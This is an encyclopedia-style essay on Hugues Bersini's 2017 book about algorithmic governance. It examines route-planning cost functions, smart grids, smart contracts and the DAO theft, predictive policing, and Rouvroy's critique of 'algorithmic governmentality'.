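# Hugues Bersini's "Big Brother is driving you": an essay on handing public goods to algorithms

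## The book, its author and its main argument

*Big Brother is driving you* is a short essay in French by Hugues Bersini, professor of computer science at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB). The Royal Academy of Belgium published it in January 2017 and later issued a revised second edition. The subtitle, *Brèves réflexions d'un informaticien obtus sur la société à venir*, means "brief reflections of an obtuse computer scientist on the society to come". The book is about algorithmic governance, in which software runs public services and enforces rules instead of officials. Bersini argues that only computing can meet the ecological, economic and social threats of an increasingly complex world, and that these threats will lead people to accept a "benevolent" Big Brother that restricts what they can do. He ends by asking whether they really want one.

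That outline comes from the publisher's six-sentence description on the back cover. *G Square* (2017), the magazine of the École polytechnique de Bruxelles, the engineering school where Bersini teaches, reprinted the description in full. Bersini (2018) went through most of the same steps and added a few in *La gouvernance algorithmique*, a set of slides marked "Sénat, septembre 2018".

### An engineer of complex systems

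Bersini, born in 1961, earned an engineering degree at ULB in 1983 and a doctorate there in 1989. Between the two, he spent three years on a European research grant at Ispra, in Italy. He then joined IRIDIA, the university's artificial intelligence laboratory, which he now heads with Marco Dorigo. IRIDIA's *Biography Hugues Bersini* credits him with about 300 papers, many of them on the automatic control of industrial processes, neural networks, and engineering methods that borrow from biology, especially the immune system. He is a member of the Royal Academy.

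On his home page, *Hugues Bersini*, Bersini lists the "modelling and control of complex systems" first among his interests. A complex system, such as an immune system or city traffic, is one whose overall behaviour arises from the interaction of many parts and is hard to infer from any one of them. Engineers control a system by measuring its state, comparing that state with a target and adjusting the inputs until the two agree. The 2017 essay applies much the same scheme to society. Sensors and digital records provide the measurements, programs process them, and the result changes what people can do.

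He had been writing for general readers for years before that. The French national library (BnF) page *Hugues Bersini* lists an introduction to emergence (2007), an attack on competition, *Haro sur la compétition* (2010), and two books of fiction. The closest forerunner is *Quand l'informatique réinvente la sociologie !* ("When computing reinvents sociology!"), which the Académie royale de Belgique published in 2016. According to the Academy's *Catalogue des éditions 2018* (2018), its thesis is that society as a whole is slower, more fragile, more racist and more unequal than the individuals who make it up, and that Comte and Durkheim, the founders of sociology, would have used computers to study this if they had had them.

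The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic example of such an effect in 1971. He showed that households which would happily live in a mixed neighbourhood, and only dislike being heavily outnumbered, can end up almost completely segregated as they move one by one. Because nobody wanted this result, appeals to conscience will do little to undo it, and something has to act on the pattern as a whole. In the 2017 essay, Bersini proposes using software to do this, and the earlier book helps to explain why a computer scientist would feel entitled to make that proposal.

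### The title, the series and the two editions

Bersini's title changes one verb in "Big Brother is watching you", the slogan of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *When 'Big Brother' Isn't Scary Enough*, an opinion piece in The New York Times, recalls that Big Brother never actually appears in the novel. He is the figurehead of a party that tries to break its citizens' free will, partly by reminding them that it may be watching. "Driving" fits the vehicles and route-planning of Bersini's first case, public transport, and also has the wider sense of steering somebody's conduct. Orwell's state needs fear because people who are watched can still risk disobeying. A state that drives its citizens would need much less fear, because they would have no more control than passengers in a vehicle.

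Bersini uses "obtus" as a joke at his own expense. He presents himself as the technician who sees a computing problem wherever he looks, which lets him argue the idea forcefully while warning readers to challenge it.

The book belongs to *L'Académie en poche*, a series of seven-euro pocket books that the Académie royale de Belgique describes as halfway between an essay and a scientific synthesis. Most of them grew out of lectures at the Collège Belgique, the Academy's public lecture programme. The lectures are free to attend, and anyone can watch the recordings, according to the Collège Belgique's *Programme 2016* (2015).

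Bersini's volume almost certainly has this origin too. In 2017 the Academy sold a boxed set of three books and a booklet titled *Vers une société sans auteur* ("Towards a society without an author"), in homage to the management scholar Philippe de Woot. It published the lectures that de Woot, Bersini and the jurist Xavier Dieux had given at a Collège Belgique session on responsibility in complex systems. Each of the three has a pocket volume from 2016 or 2017, with nearly consecutive numbers (86, 88 and 89). De Woot started from the idea that technical progress and complexity together erode responsibility until nobody can say who is responsible for what. In that context, Bersini's essay reads as a proposal to fill this gap with programs.

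*Big Brother is driving you* has two editions, which explains the apparent contradictions in its bibliographic records. The first has the ISBN 978-2-8031-0577-9 and 128 pages. It is no. 88 in the Academy's catalogue, although the cover reproduced in *G Square* still bore the code "2016-86", perhaps from an earlier plan. The second has the ISBN 978-2-8031-0661-5. A bookseller dates it to 15 January 2019 and gives it 115 pages, and an e-book shop lists it under the same ISBN as "2e édition, revue". The BnF lists the title under 2018. Since the Academy's autumn 2018 catalogue still carries the entry for the first edition, the second probably has a 2018 imprint and reached the shops in January 2019.

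Neither seller explains what Bersini revised. Both reuse the 2017 description word for word, which suggests that the main argument did not change.

### From complexity to consent

The publisher's description gives its diagnosis in the present tense and its forecasts in the future tense. It ends with a question and contains no recommendations.

Bersini's argument begins with the diagnosis that the world is growing more complex and that ecological, economic and societal threats are multiplying. In his slides, he added a loss of control and a distrust of politics "everywhere in the world". The distrust matters to the argument because complexity alone might call for more and better civil servants, but that remedy is weaker where citizens no longer trust the people who would direct them.

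Bersini then argues that three technological changes now under way together make it possible to automate the care of public goods completely. All information is becoming virtual, so a program can read the state of a road network or a power grid. Ways of connecting are multiplying, so those readings can reach the program and its instructions can travel back. Every object is turning into a computer, so a ticket gate or a heating system can carry out the instructions. If any of these changes were missing, a human being would have to step in.

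Bersini uses "public goods" ("biens publics") to mean what a society provides or protects in common, such as transport, energy and safety. Economists use the term more narrowly, for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can stop others from using. A crowded tram with a ticket barrier meets neither condition, but it is a public good in Bersini's sense.

The slides describe the technical opportunity a little differently, as computing that is "superintelligent", ubiquitous and collaborative. "Superintelligent" overstates what the slides show, and Bersini's argument in 2018 rested on the reach of fairly ordinary software. To illustrate the predictive power of algorithms, he drew a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence of items and, in this case, produces scores for recommending the next one.

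The description then forecasts that "the day after tomorrow" software will run fraud-proof public transport, hold down energy use, make contracts impossible to default on and prevent crime. The fifth sentence gives the consequence, that "deprivation will replace punishment", which is the most original idea in the description. Under ordinary law, people can commit a forbidden act, and if the authorities find out, a court hears the case and a penalty follows. Deprivation makes the act technically impossible. A fare-dodger, for example, gets no fine because the doors never open. Much else disappears along with the fine, including the hearing at which the accused might have explained why breaking the rule was the right thing to do that day.

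The rest of the book's argument depends on the forecast that, faced with urgency, "we" will agree to entrust society to a benevolent Big Brother. The phrase stands for an all-pervading software system that restricts people for the common benefit and with their consent. The slides use the pun "un big brother soft(ware) et bienveillant" and refer to algorithmic restrictions of freedoms, "but accepted and for the benefit of all". A system could meet one of these conditions and fail the other, since people might accept restrictions that mostly serve a company or a ministry, or refuse restrictions that would benefit everybody.

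The description ends with the question "But do we really want it?" and leaves it unanswered. The question makes sense only because people can accept something they don't want, as a patient accepts an amputation. If people consent to such a society because of urgency, their consent is evidence of how frightened they are, and much weaker evidence that they would choose it in calmer times.

By September 2018, Bersini took it for granted that algorithmic governance was coming and now asked how to reconcile it with "the old human governance". He had also partly moved from the forecast he made in 2017 to recommendations. He first called for a start to the "extraordinary" social transitions that the situation demands, then made recommendations about who should write the software.

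Others were using terms similar to Bersini's with a different intent. Hourdeaux (2015), in *L'algorithme n'est « pas un système de prediction mais d'intervention »*, introduced French readers to "algorithmic governmentality", the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's name for a mode of government based on big data and predictive algorithms. Rouvroy uses her term to analyse a form of power that already exists, whereas Bersini uses his more to describe something to be designed. Even so, the claim in Hourdeaux's title that the algorithm intervenes more than it predicts fits the software in Bersini's forecasts quite well, since each program is meant to change what happens.

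### Can only computing do it?

The argument starts from the claim that computing "alone" can supply the solutions, which can be read in two ways. The modest reading, that no adequate solution can do without computers, is easy to believe. An electricity grid with millions of solar panels and batteries has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and people could not do this by hand. The ambitious reading is that software can do the job and the other instruments of politics, such as taxes, treaties, public investment or a change of habits, cannot. This is much harder to defend. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the decisive instruments were the treaty itself and substitute chemicals.

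A later volume in the same pocket series, *Le développement non durable* (2018), supports the same conclusion. In it, Philippe Bourdeau, Roland Moreau and Edwin Zaccai argue that dealing with climate change requires deep changes in the economy and in ways of life. Bersini could reply that people have heard this for decades and changed little, and that software could hold them to the new habits. This is fair, but it supports only the modest reading, because it uses computing to enforce a solution that somebody else has had to find.

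Computing also produces some of the threats it is supposed to cure, as Bersini recognises. In an interview with the École polytechnique de Bruxelles, published in the same issue as the book's description, he called the disappearance of jobs through automation "very worrying" and warned that many engineering trades were under threat or needed a complete rethink. The slides instead describe the transitions as an extraordinary source of new jobs, and neither claim is supported by figures. The slides also call for taking back control from the GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) because brains, technology and data have concentrated in their hands. If so, a society that hands its public goods to software takes on a new dependence, which has to be weighed against the benefits.

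Dieux made the bluntest objection from inside the boxed set, in *L'Empire des Choses* (2017). He accepted that the law could absorb algorithmic regulation as a technique, but he worried that a community of "those who know" would confiscate power, and that quantitative reasoning would dry up public debate until individual liberty ranked as a minor value. He asked what use there would be in saving a planet where all freedom to dissent had gone. Urgency does not answer this objection, because an emergency can justify a restriction only while it lasts, and complexity, on Bersini's own account, keeps growing, so the restriction would have no obvious end date.

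The word "solutions" raises a further difficulty, because a program can find the best way to reach a precisely stated goal but cannot settle which goal a society ought to have. The description's first forecast, that transport will optimise traffic with "minimum" ecological impact, involves such a choice. The route that pollutes least may take longer or send lorries past a school, so somebody must decide how much extra travel time is acceptable for a given reduction in pollution. Bersini concedes this in the slides, where he includes elected politicians among the developers for the sake of "ideological conflicts". Once people have made the decision, computing may well be indispensable for carrying it out across a whole city.

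## Public transport and energy: software that weighs private against common interest

Bersini's first two forecasts are fraud-proof transport with the least ecological impact and sensors that keep energy use "sober". In both services, what suits one person can burden everyone else. A driver who saves ten minutes adds to a traffic jam, and a household that turns up the heating at six in the evening adds to peak demand on power stations. The software would have to weigh the private interest against the common one.

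### Fares and traffic

The two parts of the transport forecast, stopping fare-dodging and routing traffic, need different technology. A ticket gate only has to check for a valid ticket, which is a simple case of deprivation in place of punishment, while a routing program needs data on where people are and where they want to go. Gates can supply some of that data if they read a card at each end of a journey and so record the trip. Belgium had some of this technology by 2019. According to *Mobility as a Service* (De Bevere, 2019), an article for the country's central economic council, Belgian public transport operators used a standard chip card, MoBIB, which Brussels passengers could load with a single ticket for trams, buses and trains.

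Transport can be fraud-proof without software. Luxembourg ended nearly all fare-dodging in 2020 by abolishing most fares and having taxpayers cover the cost. Routing a whole city's traffic is the part of the forecast that needs computers.

### Joynjoyn's single cost function

Bersini illustrated how such routing might work with Joynjoyn, a start-up for "intermodal" journeys, which combine several means of transport. His slides date it to 2013. Joynjoyn aimed to reconcile personal interest and social harmony "dans une seule fonction coût" (in a single cost function), a formula that gives each option a number so that the software can choose the option with the lowest one.

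The slides list the inputs to the number. Some are sums of money: fares, season tickets, parking packages, petrol, electricity and fines. Others concern time and effort, such as speed, traffic jams, the time it takes to buy a parking ticket, the maximum distance, the slope and the weather. The list also includes pollution, "ecology", the risks of theft and accidents, and an unexplained entry, "values", which may stand for the weights that users give to the other inputs.

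Most of these drawbacks affect the traveller, and any good route planner would try to limit them. Pollution mainly affects other people, while traffic jams and accidents affect both the traveller and others. Taking these three into account would make the program serve the common interest as well.

Fines are the oddest entry in the cost function, because a program that puts everything on one scale has to treat a fine as a price multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that a day's parking costs €4 and that one offender in twenty gets a €50 fine. The expected fine is €2.50, so parking illegally is cheaper. Joynjoyn may have avoided this, for instance by excluding illegal options. Still, a cost function differs from a ban like the book's fraud-proof tram, because it lets a traveller break a rule when the benefit is large enough.

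### The price of a kilogram of CO2

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. A car trip takes 20 minutes, costs €4 and emits 3 kg of CO2. The same trip by tram takes 35 minutes, costs €2 and emits 0.3 kg. To compare them, the program has to turn minutes and kilograms into euros:

cost = money spent + (value of a minute × minutes) + (price of a kilogram of CO2 × kilograms)

With a minute valued at €0.20, the results are as follows.

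| Price of CO2 per kg | Car | Tram | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €8.00 | €9.00 | Car |
| €0.10 | €8.30 | €9.03 | Car |
| €0.50 | €9.50 | €9.15 | Tram |

Before emissions are priced, the tram is €1 worse than the car, but it emits 2.7 kg less. The software will therefore recommend the tram only if the carbon price exceeds about €0.37 a kilogram (1 ÷ 2.7), or €370 a tonne. That is several times the price on the European Union's carbon market in 2025, so if a programmer copied the market price, the software would still recommend the car to this traveller. Choosing the price is a political decision, even if it looks like a technical setting.

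The value of a minute matters just as much. At €0.10 a minute, the tram is the better choice even without a carbon price, while at €0.30 the car is better until CO2 is priced at about €0.93 a kilogram. Economists often estimate the value of time from what people will pay to save it, which tends to rise with income. A program that used these personal values would send well-paid people by car and badly paid people by tram, for the same trip and the same emissions. Giving everyone's minutes the same value would avoid this, but that is also a political decision.

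Antwerp's public route planner used a cruder rule. At its launch, it suggested public transport only if the journey took at most 50% longer than by car, according to VRT NWS's *Antwerp launches world’s first multi-modal route planner*. The tram in the example takes 75% longer than the car, so this rule would exclude it regardless of its emissions.

Leaving a factor out of the function gives it a weight of zero. During the California fires of 2017, the navigation app Waze directed drivers along roads close to the flames, though nobody died. According to Books & Ideas, the algorithm optimised only journey time. The dangerous roads were empty because they were closed to traffic, so they looked faster than the safe roads, which were jammed. Joynjoyn's list includes accident risk, but that would have helped only if someone had given the program up-to-date information about the fires.

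### From start-up to public service

Little information about Joynjoyn is available. Digimedia's *Mobility as a Service (MaaS) is the new hype?*, an undated page for a talk, presents a consultant from "Joyn Joyn" who offers to help individuals and companies manage the growing number of transport services. De Bevere's 2019 survey of existing and potential operators in Belgium covered Whim, Skipr, Olympus Mobility and several others, but not Joynjoyn. It had probably not become a significant player by then, and it is unclear whether it closed, merged or changed its business.

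Several of the companies in the survey sold their services to employers, and some had links to the car trade. Skipr, for example, came out of an incubator backed by the car distributor D'Ieteren, and its services included Poppy, which rented out electric cars from the Volkswagen group. A company in that position has a motive to favour its own vehicles when it sets the weights.

A public operator has less reason to do so, but Brussels struggled to attract people to its own planner. In September 2023, the city's transport company, STIB, launched Floya, an app for planning, booking and paying for trips across public transport, shared bikes, scooters and cars. *Brussels to pull the plug on ‘flopped’ Floya mobility app (update)* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that it will close on 31 December 2026. Floya cost €6 million to develop, and about 12 people maintained it, compared with three for STIB's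 ordinary app. It averaged 33,600 active users a month, above its target of 25,000, but the ordinary app had 350,000 monthly users in 2023. STIB attributed the closure partly to budget cuts and a coming ban on shared e-scooters.

The technology was probably not the main obstacle. In EPFL's *Is transport just another service?*, Jochen Mundinger, a computer scientist who founded a route-planning company in 2006, considers such all-in-one services within reach because they combine existing technology. The Brussels mobility minister blamed Floya's closure on competition from giants such as Google Maps. The closure is therefore weak evidence of how well a cost function works, but a route planner can do little for a city's traffic if most travellers don't use it.

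### Advice and tolls

Even people who open the app may gain by ignoring its advice. *The Futility of Being Selfish* (2020) models this problem mathematically. Suppose *x* cars use a road and each bears a cost of *x*^(γ−1), where γ determines how steeply the cost rises with traffic. Their total cost is then *x*^γ. If γ is 2, ten cars bear a cost of 10 each, or 100 in total. An eleventh car raises the total by 21, to 121, but its driver bears only 11 of that increase. The other ten drivers bear the rest.

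A program designed to serve everybody would choose the set of routes that minimizes a cost function summed over all drivers. No driver could then lower the total by departing from the plan. But the plan may send some drivers on a longer route than they could have taken, which gives them a reason to disobey. Getting them to comply therefore requires goodwill, a charge or some form of compulsion.

The Belgian project OptiRoutS relied on better route advice. It developed "prosocial" routing, which takes into account the harm a route does to other people. The Flemish research centre imec (2024) judged the tools highly effective and credited them with reducing cut-through traffic and the number of vehicles in school zones. It also proposed using the project's estimates of societal costs in road charging, so that drivers would pay for the harm they cause.

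New York has tested a charge on a large scale. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day, with cameras and electronic tags recording the vehicles. After a year, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported that about 11% fewer vehicles were entering the zone than before the toll. The comparison has no control group, so other changes in the city may account for some of the drop. Drivers who enter the zone can't opt out of the toll, but they can choose to pay it, travel at night for less or take the subway. The amount was openly a political decision. The original plan was for $15, and Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it in June 2024 before reviving it at the lower price.

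The Dutch programme Beter Benutten, which began in 2011, combined about 300 practical measures and had a budget of €600 million up to 2017. According to De Bevere, congestion at the worst points fell by 19%, close to the 20% target. With so many measures running together, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from software. New York's result is better evidence for Bersini's mechanism, because traffic fell after the city charged drivers for the congestion they cause others, but it is weaker evidence for full automation, since the software only collects a charge that politicians set.

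### Who chooses the route?

In a self-driving car, the same software could choose the route and follow it, so a recommendation could easily become an order. Neither the publisher's description nor Bersini's slides mentions self-driving cars or addresses whether people might still drive. These sources therefore support reading "driving" in the title only in the wider sense of steering what people do.

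In a policy note, France's high commission for strategy and planning (HCSP, 2026) imagines a self-driving car that takes its owner to work, spends the day driving elderly people to the doctor in a rural area, and returns in the evening. But the commission warns that such vehicles could also make matters worse on roads where the average car carries only 1.6 people in five seats. A self-driving car travels empty on its way to its next passenger, and it might even circle the block to avoid a parking fee if it served only its owner's interest.

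Bersini has since worked on a smaller version of the routing problem. In *Heuristic Optimal Meeting Point Algorithm for Car-Sharing in Large Multimodal Road Networks*, he and Baudru propose an algorithm that chooses where people sharing a car should meet, so that their travel times are fair. Fairness can conflict with efficiency. Suppose one meeting point gives two people journeys of 5 and 25 minutes, and another gives them 17 minutes each. The first has the lower total, 30 minutes against 34, but most people would probably call the second fairer.

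FARI, the Brussels institute for artificial intelligence that Bersini helped to create, is also involved in a project that leaves decisions to people. FARI's *Modelling Traffic* describes a simulation of the Tulipe neighbourhood in Ixelles, meant to help traffic experts schedule roadworks, avoid congestion and reduce carbon emissions. The project is much more modest than the complete automation in the 2017 forecast.

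### Comfort and the electricity grid

For energy, Bersini proposes a transition to smart grids that are decentralised and combine personal comfort with environmental responsibility. A smart grid is an electricity network that carries data about supply and demand as well as power. When power runs short, the operator of a centralised grid might switch off people's water heaters, whereas the operator of a decentralised one can send out a price, and software in each home adjusts consumption in response. The operator then doesn't need to know who is at home or how warm they like their bedroom.

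A thermostat can make this decision with a cost function much like Joynjoyn's. In another invented example, lowering the temperature by *d* degrees for an evening saves *d* kilowatt-hours, and the household values its discomfort at €0.10 × *d*², so each further degree adds more discomfort than the last. If electricity costs €0.20 a kilowatt-hour, the thermostat minimises 0.10*d*² − 0.20*d* and lowers the temperature by one degree, or by two if the price doubles during a shortage. For somebody who is ill and puts the discomfort at four times that amount, it lowers the temperature by only a quarter of a degree at the normal price and half a degree during the shortage.

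This lets people control their own comfort, but only by putting a price on it. A poor household may feel the cold as much as a rich one but accept it for a smaller saving. Its thermostat would then turn the heating down further, and poorer people would give up more comfort for the environment unless the tariff compensated them.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a similar design in 112 homes in Washington State in 2006 and 2007. Some households had fixed prices, some had prices that varied by time of day, and some had a price that changed every five minutes. In the last group, thermostats responded automatically, based on each household's chosen setting between comfort and economy, and residents could override them at any time. Participants saved about 10% on their electricity bills on average. With the help of local generators, the system kept the power drawn from outside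 below a set limit for almost the whole year.

The participants were volunteers, who may have been keener than most to save money or energy. The trial is still good evidence that a decentralised system can relieve a strained grid without forcing anyone to sit in the cold. It is much weaker evidence for the "sober" consumption that Bersini forecasts, because heating water at midnight instead of six in the evening reduces the peak but may use just as much electricity. To guarantee low consumption overall, a government would need high prices throughout the day or a limit that residents could not override. Residents could override everything in the trial, so it doesn't show whether they would accept such a limit.

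## Contracts and crime: software that makes rules unbreakable

Bersini's other two forecasts, unbreakable contracts and the prevention of all crime, leave no room for an override like the one on the Washington thermostats. An unbreakable contract needs a program that holds the money, while preventing crime usually requires predicting what people will do.

### A deposit held by a program

A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can alter.

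Suppose a tenant has to pay a deposit of €1,000. She and the landlord agree that she will get it back on 30 June unless an inspector reports damage before then. A programmer turns this agreement into code and places it on the blockchain, where both can read it but neither can edit it. The tenant pays the money, normally in a digital currency, to the program's own address, and from then on only the program can release it. If the inspector finds damage, he sends a signed message and the program pays the landlord the amount the inspector names. If 30 June passes without a message, the tenant sends a request and the program returns her €1,000. All the computers that check the blockchain run the same code on the same data, and they accept the transfer only if it matches their own result.

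The landlord can't default because he never holds the money. This works well for obligations that somebody can pay in advance, but a program can't make a borrower repay money she has already spent. Lenders on blockchains therefore usually demand collateral worth more than the loan, so these loans are little use to people who borrow because they have no assets to pledge. The program also can't detect a broken window. It depends on the inspector's report, so the tenant has to trust the inspector instead of the landlord.

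Ordinary law also excuses some defaults. A court can strike out an unfair term, or release someone who couldn't deliver because of a flood. A smart contract transfers the money before any excuse is heard, so anyone with a good one has to sue to get the money back.

### The DAO

In his 2018 slides, Bersini described blockchain as "incorruptible" and "invulnérable". Two years earlier, an attacker had taken about a third of the money in The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The fund had raised roughly $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and its investors were supposed to vote on how to spend it.

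Investors could also withdraw their share, but the program handled withdrawals in the wrong order. In simplified form, it checked an investor's balance, sent the money and only then reduced the balance. Sending ether to another program also runs that program, so the attacker wrote one that requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment. Someone with a balance of 100 could receive 100, request another 100 before the balance was reduced, and keep repeating this. Reducing the balance before sending the money would have prevented the theft.

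On 17 June 2016, the attacker diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth between $50 million and $60 million. The blockchain's computers had correctly run a defective program, and nobody had forged an entry or broken any cryptography, so in a narrow sense the blockchain was as invulnerable as Bersini said. If the code is the whole contract, it is hard to say which term the attacker broke.

A waiting period in the program stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. In an informal vote weighted by how much ether each voter held, about 87% of the votes favoured a reversal, though the voters held only about 6% of all ether. On 20 July, most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and continued the old record, which survives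 as Ethereum Classic.

Charles Cuvelliez, who taught cybersecurity at Bersini's engineering school, discussed a $60 million theft of this kind in G Square's *Les algorithmes prennent-ils le pouvoir?* (2017), a few pages before the magazine's box on Bersini's book. He said the only solution was to create a new blockchain, because nobody owned the old one and so nobody was responsible. He admired the technology for showing that people could manage without a trusted third party such as a bank or a notary, but said that when it fails, there is nothing there ("c'est le néant").

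Victims can't count on a similar rescue today. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page its staff used to approve transfers. Some people called for another reversal, but Ethereum's developers dismissed the idea because it would also have undone too many unrelated transactions.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required smart contracts for sharing data to include, as a safety feature, a way to stop or interrupt them. The description of Bersini's book refers to a contract that suffers "no possible default", whereas somebody can stop a contract that follows the EU rule. The rule covers only data-sharing contracts, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify digital law.

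### Forecasting where crimes will happen

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, so that police can act first. Place-based systems mark areas for extra patrols. The best known was PredPol, from a Californian start-up. The most favourable evidence for its method comes from a randomised trial published in 2015 by George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had helped to found the company.

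The trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's map or a crime analyst's, chosen at random. The maps marked 150-metre squares for officers to patrol when they had time. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes, against 2.1% for the analyst's. The researchers estimated that, at usual patrol levels, the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4%, while the analyst's had no significant effect.

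A 7.4% reduction would be a real benefit for a city if it lasted, but it is very far from preventing all crime, since more than 95% of crimes happened outside the algorithm's squares. *À qui profite le crime ?* (Benbouzid, 2016) attributed the success of such software with American police forces more to marketing than to predictive power.

Later evidence supports him. In 2023, the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. Plainfield's police said they had seldom used the predictions, so patrols are unlikely to have caused the misses by deterring crimes. Los Angeles had already dropped the software in 2020, and the company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. But in August 2025, the British government announced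 funding for a map, due by 2030, that would forecast where crime is likely to happen.

### Forecasting who will offend

Person-based systems score individuals. In 2013, Chicago's police began using a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence. A 2016 study by Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared them with similar people not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or a murder, but they were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because officers used the list to find suspects. Only three of the city's 405 murder victims in the list's first year had been on it. Chicago abandoned a later version of the programme in 2019.

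Better software would help, but serious crime is so rare that even very good software would struggle to avoid flagging many more people who won't offend than people who will. Suppose 100 people in a town of 100,000 will commit a violent offence next year. A tool flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. That makes 90 future offenders and 4,995 other people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would offend. The table shows what happens if the tool wrongly flags fewer people.

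| Share of non-offenders flagged | Non-offenders flagged | Future offenders flagged | Flagged people who would offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Even when the tool clears 99.9% of harmless people, more than half of those it flags are harmless, and it still misses ten offenders. Whether it is worth using depends on what the police do with the results. A visit from a social worker may do little harm to the 4,995 harmless people flagged, but barring them from the town centre would be a serious injustice. A mistake by the recommendation network in Bersini's slides would do people almost no harm.

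Deprivation makes these mistakes harder to discover. If the police restrict everyone on the list and none of them offends, the tool's record would look perfect, because nobody can distinguish the 90 people whom the restriction stopped from the 4,995 who would not have offended anyway.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned part of this practice, namely using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. Place-based forecasts generally fall outside the ban because they don't rate individuals. Systems that combine profiling with other evidence count as "high-risk" and are subject to duties such as human oversight, which were due to start in August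 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 but left the ban unchanged.

### The case for deprivation

A device can prevent some crimes without predicting them, by blocking the act itself. An alcohol lock, for example, stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. In 2011, Randy Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of these locks, mostly among convicted drink-drivers. While the locks were in place, the drivers' re-arrest rate was typically about two thirds lower than that of similar drivers without them. Such prevention is the strongest argument for Bersini's idea, because a prison sentence comes after the crash, too late to help the person in the other car.

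An alcohol lock fitted to every car also treats all drivers alike, which police officers often don't. Software can reinforce this unequal treatment. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's records of drug offences and found that it would have sent police to target black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The records reflected where officers had looked for drugs, and the algorithm would have sent them back there.

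A country where certain crimes were impossible would also need fewer prison cells. Belgium held about 13,000 people in some 11,000 prison places in 2025. When Bersini announced his debate with the political philosopher Thomas Berns in May 2017, he asked whether people would accept a society in which "deprivation of liberty" gradually replaced punishment. That phrase normally refers to prison, in French as in English, but under his proposal everyone would give up a small freedom in advance so that a few people would not later lose years of their lives.

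### What a lock cannot take into account

The idea soon reached the Belgian parliament. The Sénat de Belgique (2019), in *Les retombées, les opportunités, les potentialités et les risques*, described algorithms that act as padlocks ("cadenas") on people's behaviour for the common good. Its examples, including smart contracts and predictive policing, closely follow the list in Bersini's slides, although the passage doesn't name him. Yet the same report insists that AI should only advise and that humans should keep the final decision and responsibility, even though no human is making a decision at the moment a padlock blocks somebody.

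This matters when the rule or the data are wrong. A police officer who stops the wrong person can notice the mistake and let her go, but a lock will repeat the mistake until somebody changes the software. Good rules also have exceptions. A man who has drunk three glasses of wine may be the only person able to drive an injured neighbour to hospital, and many legal systems would excuse him on grounds of necessity. A programmer can write in the exceptions that somebody thought of beforehand, but people often plead necessity because nobody foresaw their situation.

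Disobedience has also helped to change bad laws. In January 1973, the Belgian authorities jailed the doctor Willy Peers for performing abortions, which were then illegal. His detention brought large crowds into the streets and made abortion a national political issue, and in 1990 parliament partly decriminalised it. If software had locked the operating theatre, Peers could still have written articles against the law. But he could not have helped his patients or been arrested for doing so, and no prosecutor would have had to defend the law in public.

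Deprivation also removes the hearing, or delays it until too late. In criminal law, the state has to prove its case before it punishes anyone. Deprivation takes effect immediately, and the person then has to find out who imposed it and persuade them to lift it. Belgian courts already follow a better order when they sentence drink-drivers to use an alcohol lock, because a judge hears the case before the driver loses the ability to start an ordinary car.

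### Rouvroy's "algorithmic governmentality"

Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur, has the most developed theory of what would be lost. She worked out the idea of algorithmic governmentality with Berns, who opposed Bersini in the 2017 debate. According to *L'impact de l'agenda robonumérique* (Lijnen, 2019), a working group of Belgium's lower house heard Bersini in March 2018 and Rouvroy three months later.

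"Governmentality" comes from Michel Foucault, who studied the different ways in which power directs what people do. A sovereign threatens them, while schools and barracks train them until they follow the rules unprompted. Rouvroy argues that algorithms now direct people in another way. They process huge quantities of data stripped of context, look for correlations without examining causes, and sort people into profiles. The results are used to change people's surroundings, or to send them alerts that produce a reflex before they have had time to think, so nobody needs to threaten or persuade them. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, Rouvroy (2016) describes the target of this kind of government as uncertainty itself, "the excess of the possible over the probable".

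She calls its method pre-emption and distinguishes it from prevention. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), a talk followed by a discussion with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she explains that prevention acts on the causes of an event, while pre-emption leaves the causes alone and arranges the environment so that the event can't happen. Treating a burglar's addiction would be prevention, while a system that kept him out of wealthy streets would be pre-emption. In her terms, most of what Bersini's description calls preventing crime is pre-emption.

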